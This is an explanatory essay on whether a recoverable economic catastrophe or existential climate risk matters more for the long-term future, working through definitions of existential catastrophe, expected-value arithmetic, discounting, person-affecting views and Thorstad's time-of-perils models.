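# Economic Catastrophe and Existential Climate Risk: Which Matters More for the Long-Term Future?

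## What exactly is being compared?

Philosophers, economists and risk researchers compare economic catastrophe with existential climate risk when they ask which threats matter most for the long-term future. An economic catastrophe is a fall in output and living standards across many countries that is far deeper than an ordinary recession, but that most people and institutions survive. Existential climate risk is the chance that climate change ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. Severe economic crises are fairly likely to happen again, though societies have usually recovered from them. An existential climate catastrophe is very unlikely but would, by definition, be permanent. The comparison therefore weighs likelihood against permanence, and much of it depends on how the two terms are defined.

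Two cases lie near the extremes. In the first, a worldwide depression halves output for a decade. Banks fail, hundreds of millions of people lose their jobs, hunger returns to countries that had ended it, and some governments fall. But most of the farmland, power stations and universities remain, and output recovers after ten years. In the second, warming continues until Earth can no longer support people, and humanity goes extinct.

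Even "recovery" in the first case is ambiguous. It could mean that output returns to its old level, or that it catches up with the path it would have followed without the depression. Suppose the world economy would otherwise have grown by 3% a year. If output takes ten years to return to its old level, it is still about a quarter below that path, since ten years of growth would have added 34%. If growth then resumes at the old rate, output stays ten years behind. The claim that depressions are recoverable is therefore much safer if recovery means returning to the old level than if it means catching up.

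### A scale of severity

Global catastrophe, the loosest of the terms, means an event that does very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008) lists both economic collapse and climatic change as candidates. It excludes a disaster that kills 10,000 people or costs $10 billion, includes one that kills 10 million or costs $10 trillion, and sets no exact cutoff in between. Even the higher figures are a low threshold for this comparison. World output now exceeds $100 trillion a year, so a depression that halved it would pass the $10 trillion mark in under three months. The Black Death and both world wars also qualify.

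Civilisational collapse is the loss of the industry, institutions and organised knowledge that sustain modern societies, with some people surviving. It is worse than an economic catastrophe because the survivors would have to train engineers and establish courts again, whereas a depression leaves both in place but underused.

Extinction requires even more. According to the review article *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone, across the very wide range of environments people live in, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. An event could kill billions and still fall well short of that.

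An existential catastrophe, finally, is human extinction or any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. It is a category defined by permanence, so it cuts across the scale:

| Outcome | What people lose | What remains | Existential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic catastrophe | Much of their output and living standards | Most people and institutions | No, if recovery follows |
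| Collapse, later reversed | Industry, institutions, organised knowledge | Some people, able to rebuild | No |
| Collapse, never reversed | The same | Some people, unable to rebuild | Yes |
| Human extinction | Everything | No people | Yes |

All four rows can count as global catastrophes.

A severity scale can also mislead if it rates different kinds of harm side by side. *Planetary Solvency* (2025), from the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), a British professional body, uses a five-step scale from "limited" to "extreme". "Extreme" means a loss of 50% of GDP or more for the economy, and more than 4 billion deaths for mortality. The opening case, in which output halves, therefore gets the same label as the death of about half of humanity. The IFoA warns readers to take each column of its matrix separately, because reaching a step in one column neither causes nor demonstrates the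 same step in another. It rates climate as already "severe", at about 1.3°C of warming, while economic and mortality impacts are still "limited". The matrix works well enough for risk managers within each column, but it has no step that separates reversible losses from irreversible ones, which is the distinction that matters most for this comparison.

### What makes a catastrophe existential

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified risks by scope, meaning how many people a disaster affects, and by intensity, meaning how badly it affects them. He distinguished endurable disasters, which people can recover from or find ways of coping with, from terminal ones, which annihilate their victims or cripple them irreversibly. Existential risks are both global and terminal. His examples of global but endurable risks include moderate warming, global recessions ("even major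 ones"), and a worldwide dark age, provided that it passes.

"Endurable" describes what happens to humankind as a whole, so an endurable disaster can still be severe. Bostrom counts a ten-year Nazi-style empire as endurable, and he adds that a disaster humanity could endure may be terminal for particular people and persecuted groups. A famine during a depression, for example, is terminal for those who starve.

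Most of the literature cites Bostrom's later definition, from *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). It defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out prematurely the intelligent life that began on Earth, or to cause the "permanent and drastic destruction" of that life's potential to develop in desirable ways. The second half of the definition covers some outcomes that look nothing like an apocalypse. These include unrecovered collapse; what he calls plateauing, in which progress levels off permanently far below what is technologically achievable; and recurrent collapse, in which civilisation falls and recovers in an endless cycle.

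In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord uses a simpler list of existential catastrophes: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but people cannot escape a terrible form of it. The table above has no row for dystopia because it can happen without a collapse. Ord explicitly excludes "new dark ages", terrible as they would be, because humanity could recover from them.

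All this leans on the word "potential", and Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks what losing it amounts to. Her test case is a global dictatorship that will very probably last until humans die out, with a 1% chance that someone overthrows it. Give the future a value of 100 if people are free and 2 if the regime lasts. There are then three ways to read the loss:

- If potential means the best future still possible, nothing has gone, because a future worth 100 remains possible. Greaves rejects this reading.
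- If the loss is of actual value, the takeover is an existential catastrophe in the 99% of cases where the regime lasts and isn't one in the other 1%. Nobody alive at the time can tell which case they are in.
- If the loss is of expected value, the value of each possible future weighted by its probability, the future is now worth 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 2, or about 3. Some 97% has gone, and the takeover counts as existential on the day it happens.

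Greaves favours the third reading. Her condition, simplified, is that an event C is an existential catastrophe if

V − V(C) > α × (V − V(X)),

where V is the expected value of the future as things stand, V(C) is its expected value if C happens, V(X) is its expected value if humanity goes painlessly extinct at once, and α is a large fraction. She suggests 90% and thinks 50% would also be reasonable. V(C) has to track what the event would cause. If it tracked what the event is evidence for, then merely discovering a catastrophe already under way would count as a second catastrophe.

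Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) had reached a similar definition earlier, in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, because potential is not all-or-nothing. They add that if people escape the regime, the escape is a great gain in expected value that balances the earlier loss. In their view, if the last hope of escape disappears, that is a second existential catastrophe.

The same arithmetic applies to a collapse as to the dictatorship if the survivors have a 1% chance of rebuilding. On the expected-value reading, then, a collapse can be existential when it happens even if people, with luck, later recover from it. This reading is the more useful one for choosing between precautions today, because nobody can know beforehand whether a given collapse would be permanent.

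Kemp, in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, argues that existing definitions of "existential" are not useful for assessing such threats, and *Democratising Risk* objects that abstract and ambiguous definitions hide moral and empirical assumptions. These objections have some force, since whether plateauing is a disaster depends on how much one wanted from the technology that never arrives, and "desirable" in Bostrom's definition leaves open whose desires count. They apply less to the lower rows of the vocabulary, because people with very different values could agree on whether output has halved, whether industry still works and whether anyone is alive. It seems safest to describe an outcome in those terms before arguing about its value.

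### How long, and whether for good

A very long collapse is different from a permanent one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) draws this distinction in discussing artificial intelligence, but it applies to a collapse of any origin. Essential capacities might stay reduced for centuries while recovery remains possible throughout, so failure to recover by some date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. Anyone who calls a collapse irreversible needs to explain what would stop people from rebuilding, and evidence of severe damage is not enough. Bostrom requires the same explanation from accounts of permanent collapse.

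The duration of a collapse can also be a poor guide to whether the damage is permanent. An irreversible collapse might look exactly like a reversible one for its first fifty years. In Bostrom's recurrent collapse scenario, people recover from every collapse, but the overall result is still permanent failure.

Sienicki and Sienicki insist that a low estimated chance of recovery is not the same as irreversibility, because an estimate describes what observers know while irreversibility describes the world. This is in tension with Greaves, since on the expected-value definition a low enough chance of recovery is sufficient for an existential catastrophe. The two positions are compatible as long as nobody treats improbable recovery as impossible. If there is a real chance of recovery, the calculation should include its probability.

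### Expected badness

Baum (2009), reviewing *Global Catastrophic Risks*, gives the usual definition of risk as probability multiplied by magnitude. If a hazard has several possible outcomes, its expected badness is the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by how bad that outcome would be.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hazard has a 10% chance of causing a long depression with a badness of 50, a 0.1% chance of permanently destroying civilisation with a badness of 10,000, and otherwise does nothing. The depression contributes 0.1 × 50 = 5 to the expected badness, and the permanent collapse contributes 0.001 × 10,000 = 10. Two thirds of the total of 15 comes from the collapse, even though it is a hundred times less likely than the depression. If the collapse had a badness of only 2,000, it would contribute 2, and the depression would account for most of the expected badness.

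Both inputs are open to dispute. The badness of a permanent loss depends on a moral view about the future people who would never live, and Bostrom says that no one can rank risks by seriousness without first choosing a standard of value. The small probability may also be mistaken. Bostrom points out that when an analysis finds a disaster extremely unlikely, the chance that the analysis contains a hidden flaw may easily be greater than the probability it arrived at. Most of the risk may then lie in the possibility that the analysis is wrong.

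Where effort should go depends on how much people can change the probabilities, as well as on expected badness. This is why Bostrom's 2002 paper treats a risk as more serious, other things equal, when human action can make it much more or less likely.

### Causes and outcomes

The usual question is lopsided because it compares a *recoverable economic* catastrophe with an *existential climate* catastrophe. Two causes (economic and climate) and two outcomes (recoverable and existential) make four combinations, and the question compares the mildest outcome of one cause with the worst outcome of the other. On many moral views, the existential catastrophe easily matters more because it is permanent, but we learn little from this about economies or climates.

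Bostrom's 2002 lists include climate change among both endurable and existential risks, depending on how far it goes. Moderate warming is endurable, while runaway warming, a self-reinforcing process of the kind that may have happened on Venus, is among his possible causes of extinction. Climate change could also be existential without causing extinction. One of Greaves's examples is extreme climate change that permanently and massively cuts the number of people Earth can support at any one time, without bringing the end of humanity any closer. Climate change can also cause economic losses. The IFoA warns of a 50% loss of global GDP between 2070 and 2090 without immediate policy action.

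Economic causes can also lead to a range of outcomes. Most depressions end, and Bostrom classes recessions only as endurable, but he writes that if technological and economic development slowed substantially, the scenarios of permanent stagnation would need a closer look. Economic trouble could also be a risk factor, which makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. Ord gives mass unemployment as an example in an interview with Andy Fitch. He worries that governments in distress might turn to radical policies and become less able to deal with other dangers. He thinks climate change, too, matters more as a risk factor than as a direct threat. A comparison therefore shouldn't assume that one cause never leads to existential catastrophe and the other always does, though none of this shows that the chance is large for either.

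A fair comparison includes every outcome that each cause might lead to, weighted by its probability. In the numerical example, someone who classified the hazard as "economic" and assumed recovery would count a badness of 5 and miss the 10 from permanent collapse, while someone who considered only permanent collapse would miss the 5, which comes from the more likely outcome.

Even then, the causes can be hard to separate, because one can trigger another. Warming might ruin harvests, the failed harvests might set off a depression, and a war might follow. Bostrom and Cirkovic observe that in many kinds of disaster, much of the damage comes from second-order effects on social order. A workable convention is to assign the whole chain to the cause that began it, and to ask how much worse the future looks with that cause than without it. But some collapses might need both causes, such as one that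 follows a bad harvest a healthy economy would have survived. Removing either cause would then prevent the whole loss, so the full loss belongs in both totals, and adding the totals would count it twice.

It is still worth asking how much worse it would be for humanity to end than to suffer a terrible disaster and rebuild. Derek Parfit's classic approach to this question compares peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Because the question is only about outcomes, it hardly matters whether heat or weapons cause the deaths.

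## How much worse is extinction than a disaster humanity recovers from?

Parfit (1984) wrote in *Reasons and Persons* that most people see a greater difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people than between that war and extinction. He thought the second difference was "very much greater".

Parfit's reason concerns everyone who might live after the disaster. On deaths alone he would be wrong, because in a world of 8 billion people the 99% war kills 7.92 billion and extinction kills only 80 million more. But Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If all of that possible history were a single day, he wrote, what has happened so far would be a fraction of a second (about 0.9 seconds if civilisation is 10,000 years old). The survivors of the 99% war and their descendants could still live out the rest of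 that history, which extinction would prevent.

Parfit expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would object to extinction because of the vast loss of possible happiness. Other people see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care more about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. They would object because the highest achievements in these areas probably lie in future centuries. People can therefore accept his conclusion without adding up well-being, but it does assume that the future would be long and worth having.

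Parfit seems to have been right about popular opinion. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 2,507 people in Britain and the United States to make similar comparisons. They replaced "peace" with a more neutral outcome because people have positive associations with the word, as Schubert (2018) explained in the talk *Psychology of existential risk*. Respondents wanted to prevent extinction, but most did not find it uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction that allows recovery. These results are evidence of what people believe, but they don't test Parfit's claim that those beliefs are mistaken.

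### A delay or a total loss

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) quantifies the difference between extinction and a recoverable disaster, starting with the potential lives lost through delay. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10^13 stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than 10^13 potential lives. A depression that set progress back by 50 years would therefore lose more than 10^22. This seems to imply that a utilitarian should prioritize faster growth and better technology above almost everything else.

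Bostrom thought this was the wrong lesson, because people might never settle the supercluster at all, and that would be far worse than settling it late. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can realistically affect last for years or decades. He concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years (1% of a billion years is 10 million years).

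His argument assumes that future lives count as much as present ones and that more good lives make an outcome better. Many people reject one or both assumptions.

### The arithmetic

Suppose the future would last T years and every year would be equally valuable. A disaster wipes out the value of D years, after which humanity carries on as before and ends on the same date as it would have anyway. The delay loss, as a share of the whole future, is

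D / T.

Immediate extinction loses everything, so a probability p of extinction has an expected loss of p. The setback and the risk are equally bad when p = D/T. For a setback of 50 years:

| Length of the future | Share lost to the setback | Equally bad chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years | 0.000005% (5 in 100 million) | 1 in 20 million |
| 1 million years | 0.005% | 1 in 20,000 |
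| 10,000 years | 0.5% | 1 in 200 |
| 1,000 years | 5% | 1 in 20 |

Parfit puts the time Earth will stay habitable at a billion years. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025), Ord puts the lifespan of a typical species at roughly a million years. Humanity's future could also be much shorter. If humanity faced a 0.1% risk of extinction every year and never reduced it, it would last 1,000 years on average. Someone who expects humanity to stay in that much danger has less reason to rank extinction far above a 50-year disaster, because there is less future to lose.

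We can test Parfit's claim with the same sum. If the survivors of the 99% war needed D years to recover, the war would destroy D years of value and extinction would destroy the remaining T − D years. Extinction is then the bigger step whenever T is more than twice D. If recovery takes 1,000 years and the future lasts a billion, it is bigger by a factor of about a million.

Nobody knows T, so D should be divided by the expected value of T. Averaging D/T across possible futures would be a mistake. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the future lasts 1,000 years and a 1% chance that it lasts a billion. The expected length is about 10 million years, and a 50-year setback takes only 5 in a million of that. Averaging D/T would instead give a loss of about 5%. The answer depends mostly on the small chance of a very long future, and whether it should have so much influence is disputed.

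A further correction matters if extinction is already likely. In Ord's example, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the dangers of the near term. Raising that to 81% increases the expected value of the future by 1.25%, since 81/80 = 1.0125. A delay only does harm if humanity survives, so with an 80% chance of survival, a 50-year setback in a 10,000-year future is as bad as 0.4 percentage points of added extinction risk, slightly less than the 0.5 in the table.

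### What the sum leaves out

The D/T calculation treats the disaster years as empty, so it leaves out the people who starve, lose their children and die early in a real disaster. The share is small only because the future it is measured against is so large. Fifty lost years for 8 billion people add up to 400 billion years of human life, even if they make up only 5 in 100 million of what was possible.

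The deaths can also be measured in years of human existence. Bostrom estimates that sudden extinction would cut an average of 40 years from each living person's life. The deaths in a war that killed 99% of people would therefore equal the loss of about 40 years of human existence at today's population. Adding these to a 50-year setback counts some of the loss twice, because the setback figure already treats those 50 years as if nobody were alive. But even the inflated total of 90 years is 9 in 100 million of a billion-year future, though it is 9% of a 1,000-year future.

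Suffering could add to the loss, since it can make a year worse than an empty one. Suppose each disaster year is as bad as ten ordinary years are good. Fifty such years would then be as bad as losing 550 ordinary years, 50 for the years they replace and 500 for the suffering. That is more than half of a 1,000-year future and 5.5% of a 10,000-year one, but less than a millionth of a billion-year future. Leaving out suffering therefore hardly changes the ranking on Parfit's timescale, though it can overturn the ranking if the future is short. Dividing by T also doesn't address some people's views that killing someone is wrong in a way that years of lost life don't capture, or that people now alive have a special claim to help.

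### Does a delay always cost something?

The sum also takes humanity's end date as fixed. Ord examines what happens if it isn't. He plots the value of each year over time, so the area under the curve is the total value of the future. Advancing progress shifts the curve to the left, and a setback shifts it to the right.

If the end date stays put, a setback of D years inserts D bad years near the start and pushes the last D years off the end. The loss is

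D × (value of a final year − value of a disaster year).

If the end date moves back by D years as well, nothing falls off the end. Humanity gets every year it would have had, with the disaster years in addition. The total changes by D × (value of a disaster year), which is a gain if those years are good on balance and a loss if they are bad. Ord fills the gap with years as good as the present, whereas a disaster would fill it with something worse. Suppose that a year today is worth 1, a final year is worth 10 and the setback lasts 50 years:

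| Value of each disaster year | End date fixed | End date moves back 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as good as today) | Loses 450 | Gains 50 |
| 0 (empty) | Loses 500 | No change |
| −5 (more bad than good) | Loses 750 | Loses 250 |

Which column applies depends on what eventually ends humanity. Ord considers several possibilities in his essay *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024). The sun will burn out on the same date however advanced people are by then, and the date of an asteroid strike wouldn't change either. But a nuclear war, or a civilisation's slow decay under its own bureaucracy, might come later if progress came later. In his simplest example, a technology leads to extinction soon after someone discovers it, so delaying the discovery by 50 years also delays extinction by 50 years.

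Ord doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely. His result also doesn't show that depressions are harmless, because it concerns a uniform delay to everything, including moral progress and safety measures. A real depression would delay some things more than others. If it slowed safety work but not weapons development, the future could be much worse than under a uniform delay.

A delay can also keep humanity in danger for longer. Suppose the risk of extinction is one in a million each year until progress removes it, and a disaster postpones that progress by 50 years. The extra exposure adds a 1 in 20,000 risk of extinction. That is a thousand times the share of a billion-year future lost to the delay itself (5 in 100 million), so even a small risk during the delay can matter far more than the lost time.

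### If later years are worth more

The assumption that every year is equally valuable also matters. If value grew by 3% a year until humanity's end, a ten-year delay in that growth would reduce the future's total value by about a quarter, regardless of how long the future lasted. Similarly, a ten-year depression can leave output permanently about a quarter below its previous trend.

Ord doubts that value could grow exponentially for very long. Growth of 3% a year for 10,000 years would multiply value by a number with 129 digits. He suggests instead a curve that rises with the cube of time, like the volume of space within reach of a civilisation that spreads in all directions. A future of T years then has a total value of T⁴/4, and its last D years are worth about D × T³, so a delay of D years with a fixed end date loses about 4D/T of the total. That is four times the original figure, but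 for a 50-year setback and a billion-year future it is only 20 in 100 million.

Ord concludes that advancing progress rarely matters as much as reducing existential risk. If humanity's future lasts a million years, mostly at a steady, high level of value, bringing everything forward by a year is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival. He thinks the improvement in survival would be much easier to achieve. Advancing progress would matter as much only in an unusual future, such as one whose final years are far better than the average.

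### Resources slipping out of reach

Even if the end date moves, a delay would slightly reduce how much of the universe a civilisation that one day spread between galaxies could reach. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so distant galaxies keep moving permanently out of reach of anyone setting out from here. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that the reachable volume shrinks by about one part in 5 billion each year. At that rate, a 50-year setback would put one part in 100 million of it out of reach, and losing 1% would take 50 million years.

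This is about three galaxies a year, but Ord argues in *The Precipice* that the relative loss is what matters, so waiting a year would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of surviving to set out by one part in 5 billion. By this measure, a 1% loss of the future equals a delay of 50 million years, so Bostrom's "over 10 million" looks cautious. The 50-million-year figure relies on the standard model of cosmology, which Ord describes as well supported but not settled.

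### When the loss never ends

A disaster that humanity survives might still do lasting harm, not just delay progress. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, point out that the usual argument for prioritizing extinction risk assumes that the population eventually recovers from any lesser disaster. Some population models support this assumption. In a Malthusian model, where natural resources limit population size, survivors have more land each, so they can support more children, and the population eventually recovers.

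The answer is different in other models. Suppose a war kills half of all people and destroys half of all factories, buildings and other capital. Each survivor has as much capital to work with as before, so wages and wealth per person stay about the same. If people decide how many children to have based on wages and wealth, they will have as many as they would have had without the war, and the population will always be half what it would have been. If value is proportional to population, the war destroys half the value of the future, however long that future would have lasted, which makes it as bad as a 50% chance of extinction.

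People are unlikely to keep making the same decisions about children for millions of years, and Alexandrie and Eden urge considerable caution about their estimates. But even a much smaller permanent loss can outweigh a delay. Losing 1% of the value of every future year is as bad as a 1% chance of extinction or, in a billion-year future, a delay of 10 million years.

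## Does the gap hold on other moral views?

Extinction has come out far worse than a recoverable disaster mainly because the calculations gave full weight to a very long future and to everyone who might live in it. They followed the total view, which holds that an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, whoever has it and whenever they live. People who reject the total view, or accept it but expect a short future, can dispute the result. Some of their objections shrink the gap by a factor of millions, and others barely change it.

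### Discounting

Economists usually reduce the weight they give future benefits by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a harm 100 years away counts for 37% as much as the same harm today, and a harm 1,000 years away counts for 0.005% as much. At 0.1% a year, the figures are 90% and 37%.

With a constant annual discount rate, even an endless future has a finite total weight, equal to about 100 present years at 1% and 1,000 at 0.1%. If we crudely assume that the depression that halves output for a decade also halves the value of each of those years, it destroys five years' worth of value. Without discounting, that is 5 billionths of the value of a billion-year future. At 0.1%, it is as bad as a 0.5% chance of immediate extinction, and at 1%, a 4.7% chance.

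Discounting reduces the weight of slow harms even more. If warming ended humanity in 200 years, a 1% annual discount rate would reduce that loss to 14% of what it would be today, and the depression would be as bad as a 35% chance of that later extinction. A likely depression would then easily outweigh an unlikely climate extinction.

But the reason for discounting matters. The standard formula, the Ramsey equation, is

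r = δ + ηg.

Here r is the discount rate on goods and money, δ is the discount rate on well-being itself, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. The growth term, ηg, is included because a dollar does less good for a rich person than for a poor one. That is no reason to count a rich person's life for less, so the term doesn't shrink the loss from extinction. If a catastrophe left future people poorer than we are, g would be negative, and the term would give their losses more weight.

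The discount rate on well-being, δ, can have two parts. One is pure time preference, the view that well-being matters less simply because it comes later. The other accounts for the chance that nobody will be alive to benefit, and it belongs in the calculation on any moral view because it is a matter of probability.

These distinctions were central to a dispute over the *Stern Review*, the economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 report for the British government on the economics of climate change. The *Review* rejected pure time preference and set δ at 0.1% to allow for the chance of extinction. With η at 1 and growth of 1.3%, this makes r 1.4%. Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, replied that the *Review*'s call for deep, immediate emissions cuts resulted from its near-zero δ. In his own model, δ started at 3% and fell slowly to about 1% over 300 years, and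 the best carbon price for 2005 was about $17 per ton of carbon. When he changed only δ, to 0.1%, the price rose to $159.

To show how strange a near-zero rate can be, Nordhaus imagined that scientists find a "wrinkle" in the climate system that will cut output by 0.01% from 2200 onwards. On the *Review*'s assumptions, removing the wrinkle now would be worth 15% of a year's world consumption, about $7 trillion. The people who benefited would also be much richer than those who paid. The *Review*'s growth rate would raise average consumption from $7,600 a year to $94,000 by 2200, or to $81,000 even with severe climate damage.

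This is a good objection to asking people today to make large sacrifices for slightly higher incomes in a rich future. It is a much weaker objection to preventing extinction, because extinction would leave no rich descendants to absorb the loss. Nordhaus also got a carbon price of about $20 with δ at 0.1%, once he raised η to 2.25 to match market data. Most of his disagreement with Stern therefore doesn't depend on whether future well-being matters less.

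Pure time preference would overturn the ranking, but it is hard to defend. At 1% a year, one death today would count for more than 20,000 deaths in 1,000 years. The philosopher David Thorstad notes in *High risk, low reward* that many philosophers find pure time preference difficult to justify. In *A Review of the Stern Review*, Weitzman (2007) was sceptical of Stern's formal analysis, but saw climate spending mainly as insurance against a small chance of a ruinous catastrophe that ordinary savings could not easily compensate for.

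### Counting only people who will exist anyway

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists now or will exist whatever we do. Preventing happy people from being born therefore harms nobody, and extinction is bad mainly because billions of people would die early.

Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, estimated the size of that harm. The world had 7.6 billion people with a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so in a sudden extinction each person would lose about 32.5 years, or 247 billion years in total. On the crude assumption above, each person loses about five years' worth of well-being in the depression. Extinction is therefore 6.5 times as bad as the depression, whereas on the total view it is 200 million times as bad if the future would last a billion years. If the depression had a 1% chance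 and extinction a 0.1% chance, the depression would be worse in expectation.

Lewis asked whether preventing extinction would still be worth the money. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly, and a project that cuts each year's risk by a hundredth for $1 billion. Used as single numbers, these figures give about $4,000 per year of life saved. His model used ranges and gave a mean of $9,200, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. He concluded that this was a good buy compared with extra health spending in rich countries, but not compared with the best global health programmes. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) uses a benchmark of about $100 per life-year for those programmes.

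The estimate covers extinction from all causes. If climate change accounted for a tenth of the 1%, and $1 billion cut that share by the same proportion, each life-year would cost about $92,000. But one commenter on Lewis's essay pointed out that most work against extinction also prevents lesser catastrophes, which are much more likely, and guessed that this could make the work ten times as valuable.

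If only people alive now count, a climate extinction in 200 years harms nobody who counts. Including people who will exist whatever we do does little to fix this, because climate policy affects who meets whom and when they have children. Within a few generations, almost nobody alive will be someone who would have existed whatever policy we chose. A workable version of this view has to count how many future people there will be, regardless of who they are. Extinction in 200 years would then be about as bad as extinction today, though the loss of later generations still wouldn't count.

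On some person-affecting views, a miserable future life counts against an outcome, but a happy one doesn't count in its favour. Someone who applied this consistently might welcome a painless extinction, because it would prevent all future misery. Many people take that as a reason to reject these views.

There are also reasons to fear extinction that don't depend on adding up future happiness, and McLaughlin (2024) discusses two of them in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*. Samuel Scheffler imagines that everyone becomes infertile, so humanity dies out without anyone dying early. He thinks people alive now would find much of what they do pointless, which would make extinction bad for them. Johann Frick argues that humanity is valuable in itself, so each generation has a reason to keep it going. Neither argument allows a numerical comparison between extinction and a depression,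 but both imply that the end of humanity would be worse than the deaths alone.

### If every century is dangerous

Thorstad accepts the total view for the sake of argument, but doubts that the future is long enough to support the usual conclusion. In the simplest version of his model, each century of human existence is worth v, and humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century. The expected value of the future is

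v × (1 − r) / r.

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999.

Now suppose that people can cut this century's risk by a fraction f, but can't affect later risks. Their chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v/r, which includes this century and all later ones, so the gain is

f × r × v/r = f × v.

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving it is worth half a century of human existence whether it starts at 20% or 2%, and even eliminating it would be worth just one century.

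At 20% per century, the whole future that survival makes possible is worth only 500 years. With T = 500 in the D/T calculation, a depression that destroys five years' worth of value is as bad as a one-percentage-point increase in this century's extinction risk.

Bostrom claimed that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives, because Earth could support 10^16 future lives. In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad objects that this treats existential risk as something humanity has to survive only once, when it has to survive it every century. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than a risk of 20% per century. People today have little control over the risk in most of those centuries.

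The obvious reply is that the danger may not last. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations go through a "time of perils" after they acquire the power to destroy themselves and before they learn to control it. If humanity gets through, the risk could fall and stay low. *High risk, low reward* includes a model of this, with a risk of 20% per century until the danger passes. A 10% cut in this century's risk, from 20% to 18%, is then worth the following number of centuries:

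| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The reply works only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, humanity will almost certainly die out before it ends, so later safety hardly matters. But if it lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to one in ten million per century, the same cut in risk is worth about 160,000 centuries.

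Thorstad considers three reasons to expect such a fall, and finds none of them convincing:

- Humanity may become wiser. He thinks this is too vague, and that familiar trends are too weak. Uniting the world under one government, for example, would increase the number of people its leaders cared about by no more than about twentyfold compared with a country that has 5% of the world's population.
- Richer societies may spend more on safety. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, extra consumption matters less as people get richer, and survival matters more. Thorstad objects that technology drives most of the risk, and that countries underspend on safety because others get most of the benefit. The first objection has less force for climate change, since consumption does drive emissions.
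- Settling other planets may protect humanity from a disaster on Earth. Thorstad accepts that this could help with asteroids and perhaps with climate change, but not much with engineered pandemics or hostile AI.

He leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by bringing civilisation under the control of a single entity.

*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022), an earlier version of the argument, called the hypothesis "probably false", but it can matter even if it is improbable. Someone who gives the 160,000-century scenario a one-in-ten chance should value the cut at about 16,000 centuries, even if the cut is worth almost nothing in every other scenario. Thorstad's model shows how much the ranking depends on later safety, but a sceptic could treat extinction as no more important than a depression only by being extremely confident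 that the danger will last.

### Letting tiny probabilities decide

That reply relies on a scenario its supporter thinks is unlikely, and some people consider this a mistake in itself. Suppose one project would certainly prevent the depression, saving five years' worth of value. Another would lower the risk of extinction by one in a million, which is worth 1,000 years if the future lasts a billion years. By expected value, the second project is 200 times better, but it has only a one-in-a-million chance of affecting whether humanity survives. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let such small chances of enormous gains settle a decision. One alternative is to ignore probabilities below some threshold.

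Nordhaus's more practical worry is that decisions end up on a "hair trigger". In his example, if δ were close to zero, even a 10% chance of the tiny climate wrinkle would justify paying about $1 trillion today. That amount would be almost the same if the damage began in 2400 instead of 2200, but a small change in the estimated probability would shift it by billions of dollars. He adds that governments reasoning this way might start wars now over threats they imagine centuries ahead.

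Ignoring small probabilities is also a problem, though, because small reductions in risk can add up. If 1,000 projects each lower the risk of extinction by one in a million, together they lower it by about one in 1,000. A rule that ignores such small changes would dismiss every project if applied to each separately, even if everyone agreed that the combined effect was worth the cost. It seems better to apply any threshold to the whole programme than to each project.

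The objection also has less force if the probability of catastrophe isn't tiny. *High risk, low reward* cites Ord's estimate that the existential risk from climate change over the next century is one in 1,000, and few people would call it fanatical to insure against a ruinous loss at those odds. The objection is much stronger if the true figure is one in a billion, or if nobody can estimate it to within a factor of a million.

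### Duties to the poor and to those who did not cause the warming

As a matter of justice, what people owe each other depends on who caused a harm and who can afford to prevent it, as well as on how bad it is. McLaughlin observes that philosophers who write about climate justice rarely mention extinction, and he thinks this is because they set the limit on acceptable warming far below anything that could cause it. Darrel Moellendorf argues that warming must not prolong global poverty, and puts the limit at 1.5°C. One standard Simon Caney discusses requires that people now and in the future be able to get basic goods such as food, education and healthcare.

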